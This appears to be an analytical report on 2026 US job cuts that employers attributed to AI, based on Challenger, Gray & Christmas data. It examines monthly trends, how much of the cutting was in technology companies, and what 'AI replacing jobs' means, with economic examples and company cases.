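| June 2026 | 173,568 | 173,568 |

Challenger, Gray & Christmas's web version of the March release gives the correct total of 99,470. It lists this as 3.5% of all cuts since 2023, although the firm's annual totals give 3.4%. Search Engine Journal's *AI Leads All Reasons For U.S. Job Cuts In March, Report Says* (2026) also gives 99,470, but as a number of "layoff announcements". The figure counts positions, and one announcement can include thousands.

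Challenger, Gray & Christmas does not seem to have announced the correction. The web version of its March release has no note about it, and the web version of the February release still gives 91,753. The firm had been more open about an earlier mistake. In its December 2025 report, it explained under the heading "Correction" that the November report had compared eleven months of 2025 with all twelve months of 2024.

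Later totals do not contain the error. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, gives 214,218 AI-attributed cuts from 2023 through November 2026, including 142,393 in 2026. The difference is 71,825, which matches the total at the end of 2025. The double count made the March running total about 8% too high but did not affect the monthly or yearly figures, so AI's rank as the top cited reason in March and April is unchanged.

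## Whether two months in first place were a trend

On May 8, 2026, the day after the April figures appeared, JBizNews wrote that the trend of employers cutting jobs because of AI was "accelerating". It added that workforce analysts saw AI's two months in first place as a sign of a structural shift. AI's share of announced cuts had grown from 7% in January to 26% in April.

AI remained the top cited reason for another three months and reached 40% of all cuts in May. Its share then fell to about 6% for August through October and rose back to 28% in November. Employers cited AI far more in 2026 than in any earlier year, but the spring increase did not continue.

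### The monthly figures for 2026

| Month | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI's share | AI's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% | Not first |
| February | 48,307 | 4,680 | 10% | Not first |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% | First |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% | First |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% | First |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% | First |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% | First |
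| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% | Fourth |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% | Not first |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% | Not first |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% | Not first |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% | |

The September figure for AI-attributed cuts, 3,961, was calculated by subtraction. International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026) gives the totals for October, November and the year, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) gives 116,175 through August. The result is consistent with 李's *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷* (2026), which covers the September report and puts AI at about 21% of the year's cuts through September.

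The May figures are the best evidence for an accelerating trend. AI-attributed cuts rose by 17,089 from April, while total cuts rose by only 13,619, so cuts for all other reasons fell. Challenger, Gray & Christmas said May's AI-attributed cuts were the highest for any month since it began tracking them in 2023.

August is the best evidence against a trend. Total cuts rose 58% from July, but AI-attributed cuts fell 68%, putting AI behind restructuring (16,173), market and economic conditions (15,260) and closings (6,743). 李 reported that market conditions led in September, and they led again in November, when 中财网 put them at 33% of cuts. AI cannot have led in October either. It accounted for 1,265 cuts, and the other 42,729 were spread over about 25 reasons, so at least one of those must have had more.

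### The rise from January to April

Analytics Insight's *Artificial Intelligence Overtakes Economic Factors in US Layoff Wave* (2026) described AI's share as increasing "steadily" through the year to May. But nearly all of the increase between January and April came from February to March, when the share rose from 10% to 25%.

Dell's cuts may explain that jump. The company's roughly 11,000 cuts are probably in March's AI total. If so, AI accounted for only about 4,300 of the other 49,600 cuts that month, or 9%, a slightly smaller share than in February. Without Dell, the jump would have come in April, and the "trend" that commentators saw in early May would have been one high month after three low ones.

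Another reason AI's share started low in January is that 30,000 cuts at UPS enlarged the month's total. Without those cuts, AI's January share rises from 7% to 10%, the same as in February.

Job cuts attributed to AI had also risen sharply in October 2025, then almost disappeared within two months. Employers cited AI for 7,000 cuts in September, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* (2025), and for 31,039 in October. Axios' *October layoffs hit 22-year high as labor market wobbles, Challenger says* (2025) put AI at 20% of the October total, behind cost-cutting. Cuts attributed to AI then fell to 6,280 in November and 142 in December, less than half a percent of that month's total.

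### Number, share and rank

Reports on job cuts attributed to AI use three measures: the number of these cuts, their share of all cuts, and AI's rank among the cited reasons. These measures often move in different directions.

July had about half as many AI-attributed cuts as April (10,970 against 21,490), but AI's share was higher, at 33% against 26%, because total cuts had fallen even faster, to 33,429. If employers had announced as many cuts in July as in April, the same 10,970 would have been 13% of the total. AI's share also rose in February, even though the number of AI-attributed cuts fell 39% from January.

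AI's rank depends partly on how many cuts employers attribute to each of the other reasons. AI ranked first in July with 10,970 cuts but not in November with 20,992. November had nearly as many AI-attributed cuts as April, and AI's share was slightly higher, but employers cited market conditions for about 24,900 cuts in November, compared with 7,955 in April.

Rank also doesn't show how close the result was. AI led market conditions by about 22,000 cuts in May, based on figures from CME Group (2026). In June, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, the lead was only 1,559 (14,029 against 12,470). AI led by fewer than 1,600 cuts in at least two months of the five-month run, March and June.

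The year-to-date ranking changes more slowly. In May, AI moved from third to first for the year, with 87,714 cuts against 69,645 for market conditions. It still led by 10,840 cuts at the end of August, and it remained first at the end of September.

By the end of November, AI may have lost that lead. Employers attributed 105,335 cuts to market conditions through August and about 24,900 more in November. Market conditions would have overtaken AI's 142,393 if employers had also cited them for more than about 12,200, or 14%, of the 87,275 cuts announced in September and October. Through August, employers had cited market conditions for 20% of cuts.

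The number and share of job cuts attributed to AI over several months are more useful for judging a trend than AI's rank among the cited reasons. AI can remain in first place while the number of cuts attributed to it falls, as happened in June and July.

### Why the monthly figures jump

A few large announcements can make up most of a month's cuts for any one reason. According to Axios, nearly 450 companies announced layoffs in October 2025. The average was about 340 cuts per company. A plan to cut 10,000 jobs is therefore as large as about 30 average announcements, and the reason Challenger records for it is likely to rank near the top that month.

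November 2026 is probably an example. Without the 15,600 cuts that Challenger probably recorded for Procter & Gamble, about 5,400 AI-attributed cuts remain, or 9% of all other cuts that month, the same share as in September. Some of them are probably at the insurer Allstate, which 中财网 says is cutting staff under an AI efficiency program. The 16-fold surge in AI-attributed cuts in the article's headline is roughly right but depends heavily on how low October's number was. November's number was 2% lower than April's.

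In August, one employer's explanation could have changed AI's ranking in the other direction. Telecommunications companies announced 4,113 cuts that month, nearly all of them in one company's restructuring. If that company had tied its plan to AI, and Challenger had recorded it that way, the AI total for August would have more than doubled and AI would have ranked third instead of fourth.

Layoffs are also seasonal and usually peak in the first quarter. A high January total lowers AI's share unless AI-attributed cuts rise in the same proportion. Less than four years of data is too little to tell whether AI-attributed cuts are seasonal too.

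The season does not explain the fall after July, though. From 1989 to 2025, employers announced only 3% fewer cuts in an average third quarter than in an average second quarter. Even that difference comes from the pandemic layoffs of spring 2020. Without 2020, the average third quarter is about 10% higher. In 2026, total cuts fell 43% from the second quarter to the third, and AI-attributed cuts fell 75%, from 74,098 to 18,393. (李 gives the 43% as the fall from a year earlier, but that was 36%.)

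A change in how employers explain layoffs could account for some of the fall in cuts attributed to AI. In August, as those cuts fell, cuts attributed to restructuring reached their highest monthly total since January, and the two reasons are hard to tell apart. The published totals cannot show whether companies that would have cited AI in May were citing restructuring for similar cuts in August.

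### How Andy Challenger explained the changes

Andy Challenger's public comments were more cautious than the claim of a structural shift. In January, he said it was hard to tell how much AI was affecting layoffs. A month later, in a comment carried by Trading Economics' *October US Job Cuts Reach 22-Year High*, he called AI "the big story" for technology companies but only one of several pressures on them. In April, he left open whether AI was doing the work of the eliminated roles.

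In May, when AI peaked as a cited reason for job cuts, Challenger, Gray & Christmas wrote in the headline of its release that AI "drives" the month's cuts. In the same release, Andy Challenger said that AI "isn't yet the jobpocalypse some predicted" and compared it to spreadsheets and email, which made workers more productive. He expected the effect to grow, and said the open question was how fast AI would change the workforce, not whether it would. One month's job-cut announcements are weak evidence for or against that forecast.

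When the July figures came out, Andy Challenger said employers were now citing AI aggressively. In August, AI-attributed cuts fell by more than two-thirds. The comments in that month's release were about hiring, particularly whether companies were really filling the jobs they had announced, and did not mention AI. In September, 李 reported, Challenger described employers as waiting to see what would happen with energy costs, the war in Iran, interest rates and health care prices.

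Challenger, Gray & Christmas mentioned AI again in its explanation when job cuts attributed to AI rose again. "November broke a run of quiet months," Andy Challenger said in the firm's release, and attributed the increase to economic conditions and to companies reorganizing around automation and AI. These comments describe each month reasonably well, but they offer little help in deciding whether the spring was the start of a lasting trend, because their emphasis changes with the latest total.

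### Growth since 2023 and the comparison with autumn 2025

The annual totals are the strongest evidence of a lasting change. Employers cited AI for 4,247 cuts in 2023, 12,742 in 2024, 54,836 in 2025 and 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026. AI's share of all cuts rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, 4.5% and 21% over the same periods. Even with the "possibly AI" cuts added to the 2025 total, the eleven-month total for 2026 is nearly twice as large.

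All of the growth in job cuts attributed to AI from 2025 to 2026 came before September. Employers attributed 116,175 cuts to AI from January through August 2026, compared with 10,375 in the same months of 2025. In the autumn, the number was lower than a year earlier, and AI's share of all cuts was the same.

| | AI-attributed cuts, 2025 | Share | AI-attributed cuts, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
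| September | 7,000 | 13% | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 31,039 | 20% | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 6,280 | 9% | 20,992 | 28% |
| Three months together | 44,319 | 16% | 26,218 | 16% |

Each three-month total depends mainly on one very large month, so the equal shares are partly a coincidence. Still, they don't fit well with a trend that was accelerating in May. International Business Times reported that AI-attributed cuts through November were up 160% from the same period of 2025. That figure is correct but doesn't show that the increase had stopped.

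Grouping the months around AI's run in first place gives a similar result. Employers attributed 12% of announced cuts to AI from September 2025 through February 2026, 31% from March through July, and 14% from August through November. The last figure would be about 7% without Procter & Gamble's plan.

This pattern fits a lasting increase that began in autumn 2025, when AI's share of cuts rose from about 1% to more than 10%, plus a temporary surge in spring and summer 2026. Four months is a short period for judging what came after the surge, and one announcement from another large company could change the average.

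Some employers expect to cite AI again. EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026) describes a November poll of 1,000 managers at US companies with more than 100 employees, in which 56% expected layoffs in the first half of 2027. The managers linked the planned cuts to AI or automation almost as often as to weak sales (41% against 43%). They could choose several reasons, whereas Challenger counts each cut under one, so the 41% is not a forecast of AI's share in the monthly report. The poll also did not cover how many jobs the companies would cut, which would largely determine AI's place in the ranking.

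## How much of the cutting was in technology companies

Technology companies announced 33,361 job cuts in April 2026, 40% of the month's total. They announced 85,411 from January through April, 33% more than in the same months of 2025 and the most since 2023, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers outside technology and government announced about 20% fewer cuts than a year earlier.

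Technology cuts and AI-attributed cuts both peaked in May 2026 and had dropped sharply by August. This similarity suggests that most of the employers citing AI in the spring were technology companies, but the firm's April release does not break down the reasons by industry. Technology companies can lead all industries in job cuts for reasons unrelated to AI, and employers in other industries can cite AI. In November 2026, at least two-thirds of AI-attributed cuts were outside technology.

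### Cuts outside technology and government

The 20% fall comes from subtracting the two industries' job cuts from each year's total. The retail figures come from the tables in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2026 Challenger Report* (2026).

| Announced job cuts, January to April | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employers | 602,493 | 300,749 | −50% |
| Government | 282,227 | 11,419 | −96% |
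| Technology | 64,118 | 85,411 | +33% |
| All except government and technology | 256,148 | 203,919 | −20% |
| Retail | 64,319 | 10,065 | −84% |
| All except government, technology and retail | 191,829 | 193,854 | +1% |

Retailers account for the whole 20% fall, since the other industries combined announced almost the same number of cuts in both years. Retailers had announced 38,956 cuts in February 2025 alone, when employers attributed 35,172 cuts to bankruptcy.

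That result depends in turn on UPS. Without its 30,000 cuts in January 2026, layoffs in the remaining industries would have been down 15%. The figures are good evidence that layoffs were not rising across the economy in early 2026, but they don't show a broad decline either.

### How many AI-attributed cuts were in technology

Technology companies announced 33,361 job cuts in April, and employers in all industries attributed 21,490 cuts to AI. Even if all the AI-attributed cuts were at technology companies, at least 11,871 technology cuts (36%) had another recorded reason. By the same calculation, at least 36,276 technology cuts (42%) from January through April had another recorded reason.

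The April totals don't show how many of the 21,490 AI-attributed cuts were in technology. Other industries announced 50,026 cuts that month, so all of the AI-attributed cuts could have been outside technology. In principle, they could also all have been in technology.

The best evidence that technology companies made most of the job cuts attributed to AI comes from Andy Challenger, whose firm has the underlying records. In May he called technology the "primary industry" citing AI. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026), he said that AI-related cutting "has been limited outside of the Tech sector". He did not give a number either time.

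The next table repeats the subtraction for the other months. A zero means only that the totals don't establish a minimum.

| 2026 | Technology cuts | Share of all cuts | Technology cuts with another reason, at least | AI-attributed cuts outside technology, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 22,291 | 21% | 14,667 | 0 |
| February | 11,039 | 23% | 6,359 | 0 |
| March | 18,720 | 31% | 3,379 | 0 |
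| April | 33,361 | 40% | 11,871 | 0 |
| May | 38,242 | 39% | 0 | 337 |
| June | 15,503 | 34% | 1,474 | 0 |
| July | 9,867 | 30% | 0 | 1,103 |
| August | 6,103 | 12% | 2,641 | 0 |
| September and October | 16,375 | 19% | 11,149 | 0 |
| November | 6,949 | 9% | 0 | 14,043 |

November is the only month in which the totals show whether most AI-attributed cuts were in technology. Employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts that month, and technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts for any reason, so at least 14,043 of the AI-attributed cuts were in other industries.

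The increase in technology job cuts over 2025 also shrank in the autumn. Cuts from January through June were 83% higher than a year earlier, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). By the end of November, the total for the year was 178,450, only 16% higher than a year earlier. Technology companies announced 23,324 cuts from September through November, less than half of the 51,297 in the same months of 2025.

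### The companies behind the technology totals

Three companies account for about 60% of the 52,050 technology cuts in the first quarter. Amazon announced 16,000 in January, the payments company Block announced more than 4,000 in February, and Dell disclosed about 11,000 in its annual filing in March.

Of the three, Block made the clearest connection to AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Block was cutting its staff by roughly 40%, from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI tools and "smaller and flatter teams" allowed a new way of working. Amazon was reducing layers of management, while Dell, in a filing quoted by CFO Dive, mentioned "business modernization" and a wish to align investments with its priorities.

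Block probably accounts for most of the 4,680 AI-attributed cuts in February, and it could be classed as either technology or financial technology. Challenger has a separate category for financial technology but recorded only 110 cuts there in February, so it must have counted Block's cuts in another category. CFO Dive (2026) counted Block among the technology companies behind the increase in early 2026. If Challenger had classed Block as financial technology, most of February's AI-attributed cuts would have been outside the technology industry.

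The firm did not name the companies behind April's technology total. Business Report listed Meta, Amazon, Coinbase, PayPal, Oracle and Atlassian as companies that had tied large cuts at least partly to AI, but did not give the size of those cuts. The state totals, which can reflect where a company is headquartered, offer some clues.

Employers in Texas announced 19,712 cuts in April, compared with about 2,000 each in May and June. Oracle, which is based in Austin, may account for much of the Texas figure. Its layoffs had reportedly begun in late March, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *March 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). Any single plan to cut more than 10,000 jobs would have to be in technology, since no other industry announced that many cuts in April.

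Employers in California, where Meta has its headquarters, announced 8,645 job cuts in April and 35,101 in May. Challenger therefore can't have counted more than 8,645 Meta cuts in California in April, and must have counted any others in another month or state. Its releases mention only the Meta cuts in the Reality Labs division and don't give a number.

Buyouts may explain many of the April technology cuts that were attributed to reasons other than AI. Employers reported 9,295 buyouts that month and a total of 9,646 job cuts in Washington state, which would be consistent with one large buyout offer by a technology company there. But government bodies announced 9,149 cuts in April, most of them listed in the District of Columbia, so most of the buyouts could have been federal.

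HR Dive (2026) reported that Block, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and the social media company Snap announced AI-driven layoffs in the first half of the year. The list of technology companies citing AI is therefore fairly long, but a few very large employers account for most of the monthly totals.

### AI-attributed cuts in other industries

The chemical industry's AI-attributed cuts came mainly from Dow. Dow (2026) announced on January 29 that it would eliminate about 4,500 roles under a plan to raise annual operating earnings by at least $2 billion, "in part by utilizing AI and automation". If Challenger recorded all 4,500 under AI, they made up 59% of January's AI-attributed cuts, so most of that month's AI-attributed cuts were outside technology.

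It is unclear how much of Dow's plan depended on AI. The company also wanted to simplify its operations and cope with a "prolonged trough" in its industry. Its sales in the last quarter of 2025 were 9% lower than a year earlier, according to Chemical Processing (2026), and a spokesperson declined to say how many of the cuts were directly related to AI. Andy Challenger named foreign competition as another cause of the industry's layoffs.

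Financial technology companies announced 5,731 cuts in May and attributed most of them to AI. So at least 2,866 of May's AI-attributed cuts were outside technology, well above the minimum of 337 calculated from the totals alone. PayPal and Coinbase may be among these companies, because the firm recorded no financial technology cuts in April and Business Report had named both by early May. These cuts are a weak sign of AI spreading to new industries, since these companies are in many ways technology companies that handle money.

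In July, at least 1,103 AI-attributed cuts were outside technology. Visa's cuts probably account for them. Challenger recorded no financial technology cuts that month, so it most likely classified Visa as a financial company.

The November cuts were less concentrated in technology companies. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, mostly at Procter & Gamble, for which Challenger probably recorded 15,600. If all of those are in the AI total, at most 5,392 of the month's AI-attributed cuts were at technology companies. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, the industry's highest monthly total on record, slightly above the 5,459 of November 2008. They attributed some of these to AI, which would lower the maximum for technology companies further.

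Dow had tied job cuts to AI in January and Visa in July, although 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) later described the practice as "previously confined to tech". The difference in November was the number of jobs involved, most of which were in one manufacturer's plan for the years to 2030.

Procter & Gamble had also announced cuts in August, three months before it was a leading example of AI-attributed cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) named it and the cosmetics company Estée Lauder as the main sources of 10,057 consumer products cuts. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, went from no cuts in July to 8,743 in August. If the company accounted for most of those, Challenger must have recorded at least some of them under a reason other than AI, because employers across all industries attributed only 3,462 cuts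 to AI that month.

### Why technology companies cut the most

Technology companies were cutting many jobs before many employers cited AI. In the first quarter of 2023 they announced 102,391 job cuts, 38% of the total for all industries. Technology's 40% share in April 2026 therefore does not by itself indicate that AI was responsible.

The usual explanation for the 2023 layoffs is over-hiring. Technology companies expanded quickly from 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic moved work, shopping and entertainment online, and had too many employees once growth slowed. In late 2025, Andy Challenger still described some industries as "correcting after the hiring boom of the pandemic" (Carrier Management, 2025). He also blamed over-hiring for part of Amazon's January cuts, which came three months after the company announced up to 14,000 other corporate cuts.

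Over-hiring explains technology companies' job cuts in 2023 better than their cuts in 2026. These companies announced 113,944 cuts in the first four months of 2023 and 64,118 in the same months of 2025, as would be expected if they were gradually finishing their correction. The rise to 85,411 in the same months of 2026 doesn't fit that explanation, unless companies such as Amazon had put off much of the correction for three years.

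The rise may have been in technology because AI can write code, and programmers make up a larger share of the workforce there than at a retailer or a hospital. Andy Challenger said in March that "the actual replacing of roles" was visible in technology companies because AI can take over coding functions, while other industries were still testing what it could do. Dorsey's account of Block is consistent with this explanation.

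Challenger does not publish the occupations of the people whose jobs employers cut. Business Report's summary mentions management layers, customer-facing roles and administrative roles, but not programmers. Technology cuts also fell 84% from May to August, which is difficult to explain by AI's ability to code, since that did not get worse over those three months. Companies might have made one large reduction in the spring and had no need to repeat it, in which case the later figures would be weak evidence of how much programming AI was doing.

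Some technology companies were also paying for data centers and chips to run AI. In March, Andy Challenger said that companies were moving budgets toward AI "at the expense of jobs". HR Dive named Microsoft and Meta as continuing to invest heavily in AI. The pressure to cut jobs to fund this spending would be strongest at the few companies with the largest AI budgets, and it would affect all kinds of staff, including those whose work AI cannot do. This explanation fits companies like Meta better than those like Block, which attributed its cuts to the AI tools themselves.

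A fall in software share prices in early 2026 may have added to the pressure. Cingari (2026), in *AI Killed Software, Now It's Killing Jobs*, attributed the selloff to investors' fears that AI would make complex code cheap to produce and reduce demand for business software sold by subscription. These fears give executives a reason to cut costs even if their own AI tools have replaced nobody. But the evidence for this explanation is thin, because the fears concern companies that sell subscription software, such as Atlassian, while Amazon and Dell, which made the largest known cuts of the first quarter, mainly sell other things.

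Technology companies also faced regulation abroad, weaker digital advertising, and rising labor and borrowing costs, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas in February. Any of these could account for some of the 36,276 or more technology job cuts through April that had a reason other than AI.

Over-hiring and ordinary business pressures are enough to explain why technology cuts more jobs than any other industry in most years. They explain less well why technology cuts rose in the spring of 2026 while combined cuts in most other industries did not. AI is a plausible part of the explanation, but the published totals don't distinguish cuts made because AI could write code from cuts made to pay for AI.

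### Technology companies were also hiring

By July, technology companies had announced plans to hire for 17,231 jobs since January, the most of any industry, compared with 14,704 for automotive companies. Technology had led since May, when the table in the firm's release gave it 13,480, although the text of the same release puts automotive companies first with 12,258.

Technology companies announced most of their planned hires in May, when their job cuts also peaked. They announced 11,250 hires that month, after only 2,230 by the end of April, half as many as a year earlier. Through July they announced nearly nine cuts for every planned hire.

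Challenger, Gray & Christmas classifies jobs by the employer's industry, so its technology figures can include both warehouse workers and programmers at the same company. For 2025, it recorded 258,599 planned technology hires, of which companies had announced only 5,570 by the end of August. The size and timing of the rest suggest temporary holiday staff, most likely at Amazon, whose job cuts Challenger also counts under technology.

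## Automating tasks, replacing jobs and paying for AI

When Challenger, Gray & Christmas published the April figures, Andy Challenger said that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs at technology companies, "the money for those roles is" being replaced. He presumably meant that the companies were spending the salaries on AI instead.

People who say that AI cost a job can mean at least four things, and different evidence would support each one.

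| Meaning | What the employer does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Job replacement | Eliminates a position because software now does its work | Records of the software doing the same work at similar quality, with no colleague or contractor taking it over |
| Smaller team through task automation | Has software do part of many jobs and divides the rest among fewer people | Output per person rises once the tools are in use, and the remaining staff take over tasks from those who left |
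| Budget reallocation | Eliminates a position to free money for AI spending, whether or not AI does its work | Budgets that move the savings to AI, and cuts in work that AI does not do |
| Anticipatory cut | Eliminates a position because it expects AI to do its work later | Tools that are unfinished or still on trial when the job ends |

Outsiders rarely see most of this evidence, because companies publish their headcount and total spending but seldom report how much work a particular tool does. The meanings can also overlap. A cut made in anticipation of AI becomes job replacement if the software later does the work, and a company may use the money it saves on salaries with one AI tool to pay for the next.

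### Andy Challenger's remarks in March and April

In March, Andy Challenger had gone further and said that AI was already replacing coding roles at technology companies. He said in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) that in other industries AI "can't replace jobs completely" but "is costing jobs". Both can be true, because software that does a third of a job can't replace it but may let two people do the work of three. He also said that many companies were rewriting job descriptions around what AI can do, which means automating tasks while keeping people in the jobs.

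The April remark is more about budgets than about what AI can do. It is hard to verify for technology companies in general, because a company that dismisses staff and buys more chips in the same year might have done either without the other.

Most of the April coverage repeated the remark about money, but outlets also used phrases such as "top driver" and "AI-driven cuts", which fit any of the four meanings. A month earlier, CFO Dive (2026) had opened its article by calling AI the "leading cause" of layoff announcements, then quoted Andy Challenger's March distinction in full.

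### Ten people and 20% less work

Suppose a translation agency employs ten people, who each work 40 hours a week and translate one page an hour. Together they translate 400 pages a week. The agency then adopts an AI tool that cuts the time per page by 20%, to 48 minutes. The ten people can now translate 500 pages a week, 25% more. If the agency keeps producing 400 pages, the work takes 320 hours a week, which is enough for eight people.

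| Pages sold per week | Change in output | Hours needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0% | 320 | 8 |
| 450 | +12.5% | 360 | 9 |
| 500 | +25% | 400 | 10 |
| 600 | +50% | 480 | 12 |

The tool is equally good in every row. The number of jobs depends on how many pages customers buy.

That depends partly on the price. If wages are the agency's only cost and it passes the whole saving on to customers, the price of a page falls by 20%. The elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how strongly sales respond to price. If it is constant, the agency needs 400 × 0.8^(1−*e*) hours of work a week. With an elasticity of 1, sales rise by 25% and all ten people keep their jobs. With an elasticity of 0.5, the agency needs 358 hours, or about nine people. With an elasticity of 2, it needs 500 hours and has to hire.

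Real companies have costs besides wages, which makes it harder to keep all ten people. If wages are half of the agency's costs, the price falls by only 10%, and demand needs an elasticity of about 2.1 to produce the same 25% rise in sales. If the agency keeps the saving as profit, the price doesn't fall at all. Demand for some work hardly depends on price. A payroll department has as many payslips to process as the company has employees, however cheap each one becomes, so a cut to eight people is more likely.

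This way of thinking comes from economists who treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that computers replaced people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and made people more productive in nonroutine tasks such as solving problems and persuading others. They classed legal writing as nonroutine. AI can now draft contracts, so computers can do some tasks that were on the nonroutine list, but dividing jobs into tasks still helps explain how automation affects them.

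In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) separated three effects of automation on the demand for labor. The displacement effect occurs when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect occurs when lower costs raise demand for the tasks that people still do. The reinstatement effect occurs when new tasks for people are created, which can add work. At the agency, the tool displaces 80 hours of work a week. Selling 100 more pages brings back 80 hours, and checking the tool's drafts might add a few more.

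Acemoglu and Restrepo were most concerned about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers but save little money. These can be worse for employment than very good technologies. If the AI tool costs nearly as much as two translators, the agency can barely lower its price, so the translators may lose their jobs without any growth in sales to bring the work back.

The 20% figure is invented, but some measured figures are not far from it. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, describes a call-center study in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15%. At that rate, the same number of calls takes 13% fewer hours. In another study, programmers using the coding tool GitHub Copilot finished tasks 56% faster, but a programmer's week also includes meetings and other work that the tool may not speed up.

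Going from ten people to eight also requires remaining staff who can do each other's work, because the tool has removed a fifth of each job rather than two whole jobs. Translators of the same language can share the remaining pages, but if each of the ten handles a different language, the agency may be unable to let anyone go. The agency could also shrink without layoffs by not replacing two people who resign. Human resources executives cited in the Stanford brief see AI's effects less in layoffs than in merged roles and avoided hiring, which the Challenger count mostly misses.

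Output per person helps distinguish some of the four meanings. It rises from 40 to 50 pages whether the agency keeps ten people and sells more or keeps eight and sells the same amount. Higher productivity suggests that the tool works, but not that anyone lost a job. If the agency instead lays off two people to pay for an AI project unrelated to translation, the remaining eight produce 320 pages, and output per person stays at 40.

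Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* that the consultancy Oxford Economics had applied a similar test to the whole economy. It argued in January that productivity growth should be accelerating if AI were replacing labor at scale, and that it generally wasn't. This test is too coarse to check the Challenger figures. The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI from January through November 2026 are fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 160 million US jobs, so national productivity would hardly change even if AI had taken over all of that work.

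### Block, Salesforce, Atlassian and Autodesk

Four companies whose cuts the press linked to AI gave quite different explanations. The positions in the table are worldwide totals.

| Company | When it disclosed the cuts | Positions | Share of staff | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | September 2025 | About 4,000 | 44% of customer support | Job replacement |
| Autodesk | January 2026 | About 1,000 | 7% | Mostly none of the four |
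| Block | February 2026 | Over 4,000 | About 40% | Smaller team through task automation |
| Atlassian | March 2026 | About 1,600 | 10% | Budget reallocation |

Salesforce, which sells business software, has the strongest case for saying that AI replaced jobs. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". AI agents and human staff had each handled about 1.5 million customer conversations over the same period, with similar satisfaction scores, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*. If the total number of conversations had not changed, AI had taken over about half of the staff's conversations, which roughly matches the 44% fall in staff. The software was already in use, so the cuts were not based only on what AI was expected to do.

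The match is less exact than it looks. If AI took mainly the easy questions, half of the conversations would be less than half of the work. Salesforce also sells the AI agents Benioff praised. Mitchell (2025) reported in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* that a former employee disputed Benioff's account and called the technology "not ready for primetime". Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of the support staff to other work, including sales, so fewer than 4,000 people lost their jobs at the company.

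Mitchell also cites observers who pointed to ServiceNow, a competitor that kept its headcount steady even though AI was handling 75% of its customer queries. If that is right, two competitors automated much of the same kind of work and only one cut its staff.

Salesforce also used AI for work that no employee had been doing. Over 26 years, it had failed to call 100 million sales leads because it lacked the staff, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs*, and AI was now working through about 10,000 a week. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take about 190 years. Here AI adds output without taking anyone's job, as at the translation agency when customers want more pages.

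In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, Jack Dorsey attributed the company's job cuts to the tools it was building, writing that "a significantly smaller team" using them "can do more and do it better". Block forecast gross profit of $12.20 billion for 2026, 18% more than in 2025, with about 40% fewer people. If gross profit were proportional to the amount of work done, each remaining employee would have to do about twice as much as before, so AI would have to cut the time each task takes by about half.

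Gross profit can grow without a matching increase in work, though. Lending through Borrow, a loan product in Block's payments app, more than tripled in a year, and loans made by software need few additional staff. The forecasts therefore don't show that AI had doubled employees' productivity.

They also don't show where the salary money went. Block's forecasts for gross profit and adjusted operating income imply that the costs between the two will rise from about $8.3 billion to $9.0 billion, despite the smaller staff. Some of the increase could be spending on AI, which would fit Andy Challenger's April remark, but some could also be losses on unpaid loans, which grow as a company lends more.

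Block is hard to classify for other reasons. Dorsey wrote that the company was already seeing the benefits of AI internally, which points to task automation. But some of the tools were still being built, and he wanted to make the change before Block had to, which sounds like an anticipatory cut. Block had also been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026), so it might have cut some of these jobs without AI.

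Later results give Dorsey some support. *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that he said in August that AI was helping the company develop and ship products faster despite the cuts. If so, Block could do without many of the people who left, perhaps because AI took over their tasks or because the company had too many employees to begin with.

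Atlassian, which makes software for workplace teams, is the clearest case of budget reallocation. It told staff that the cuts were a way to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales" (Atlassian, 2026). Some of the money was for selling to large customers, which may mean hiring salespeople. The company also wanted to become profitable sooner.

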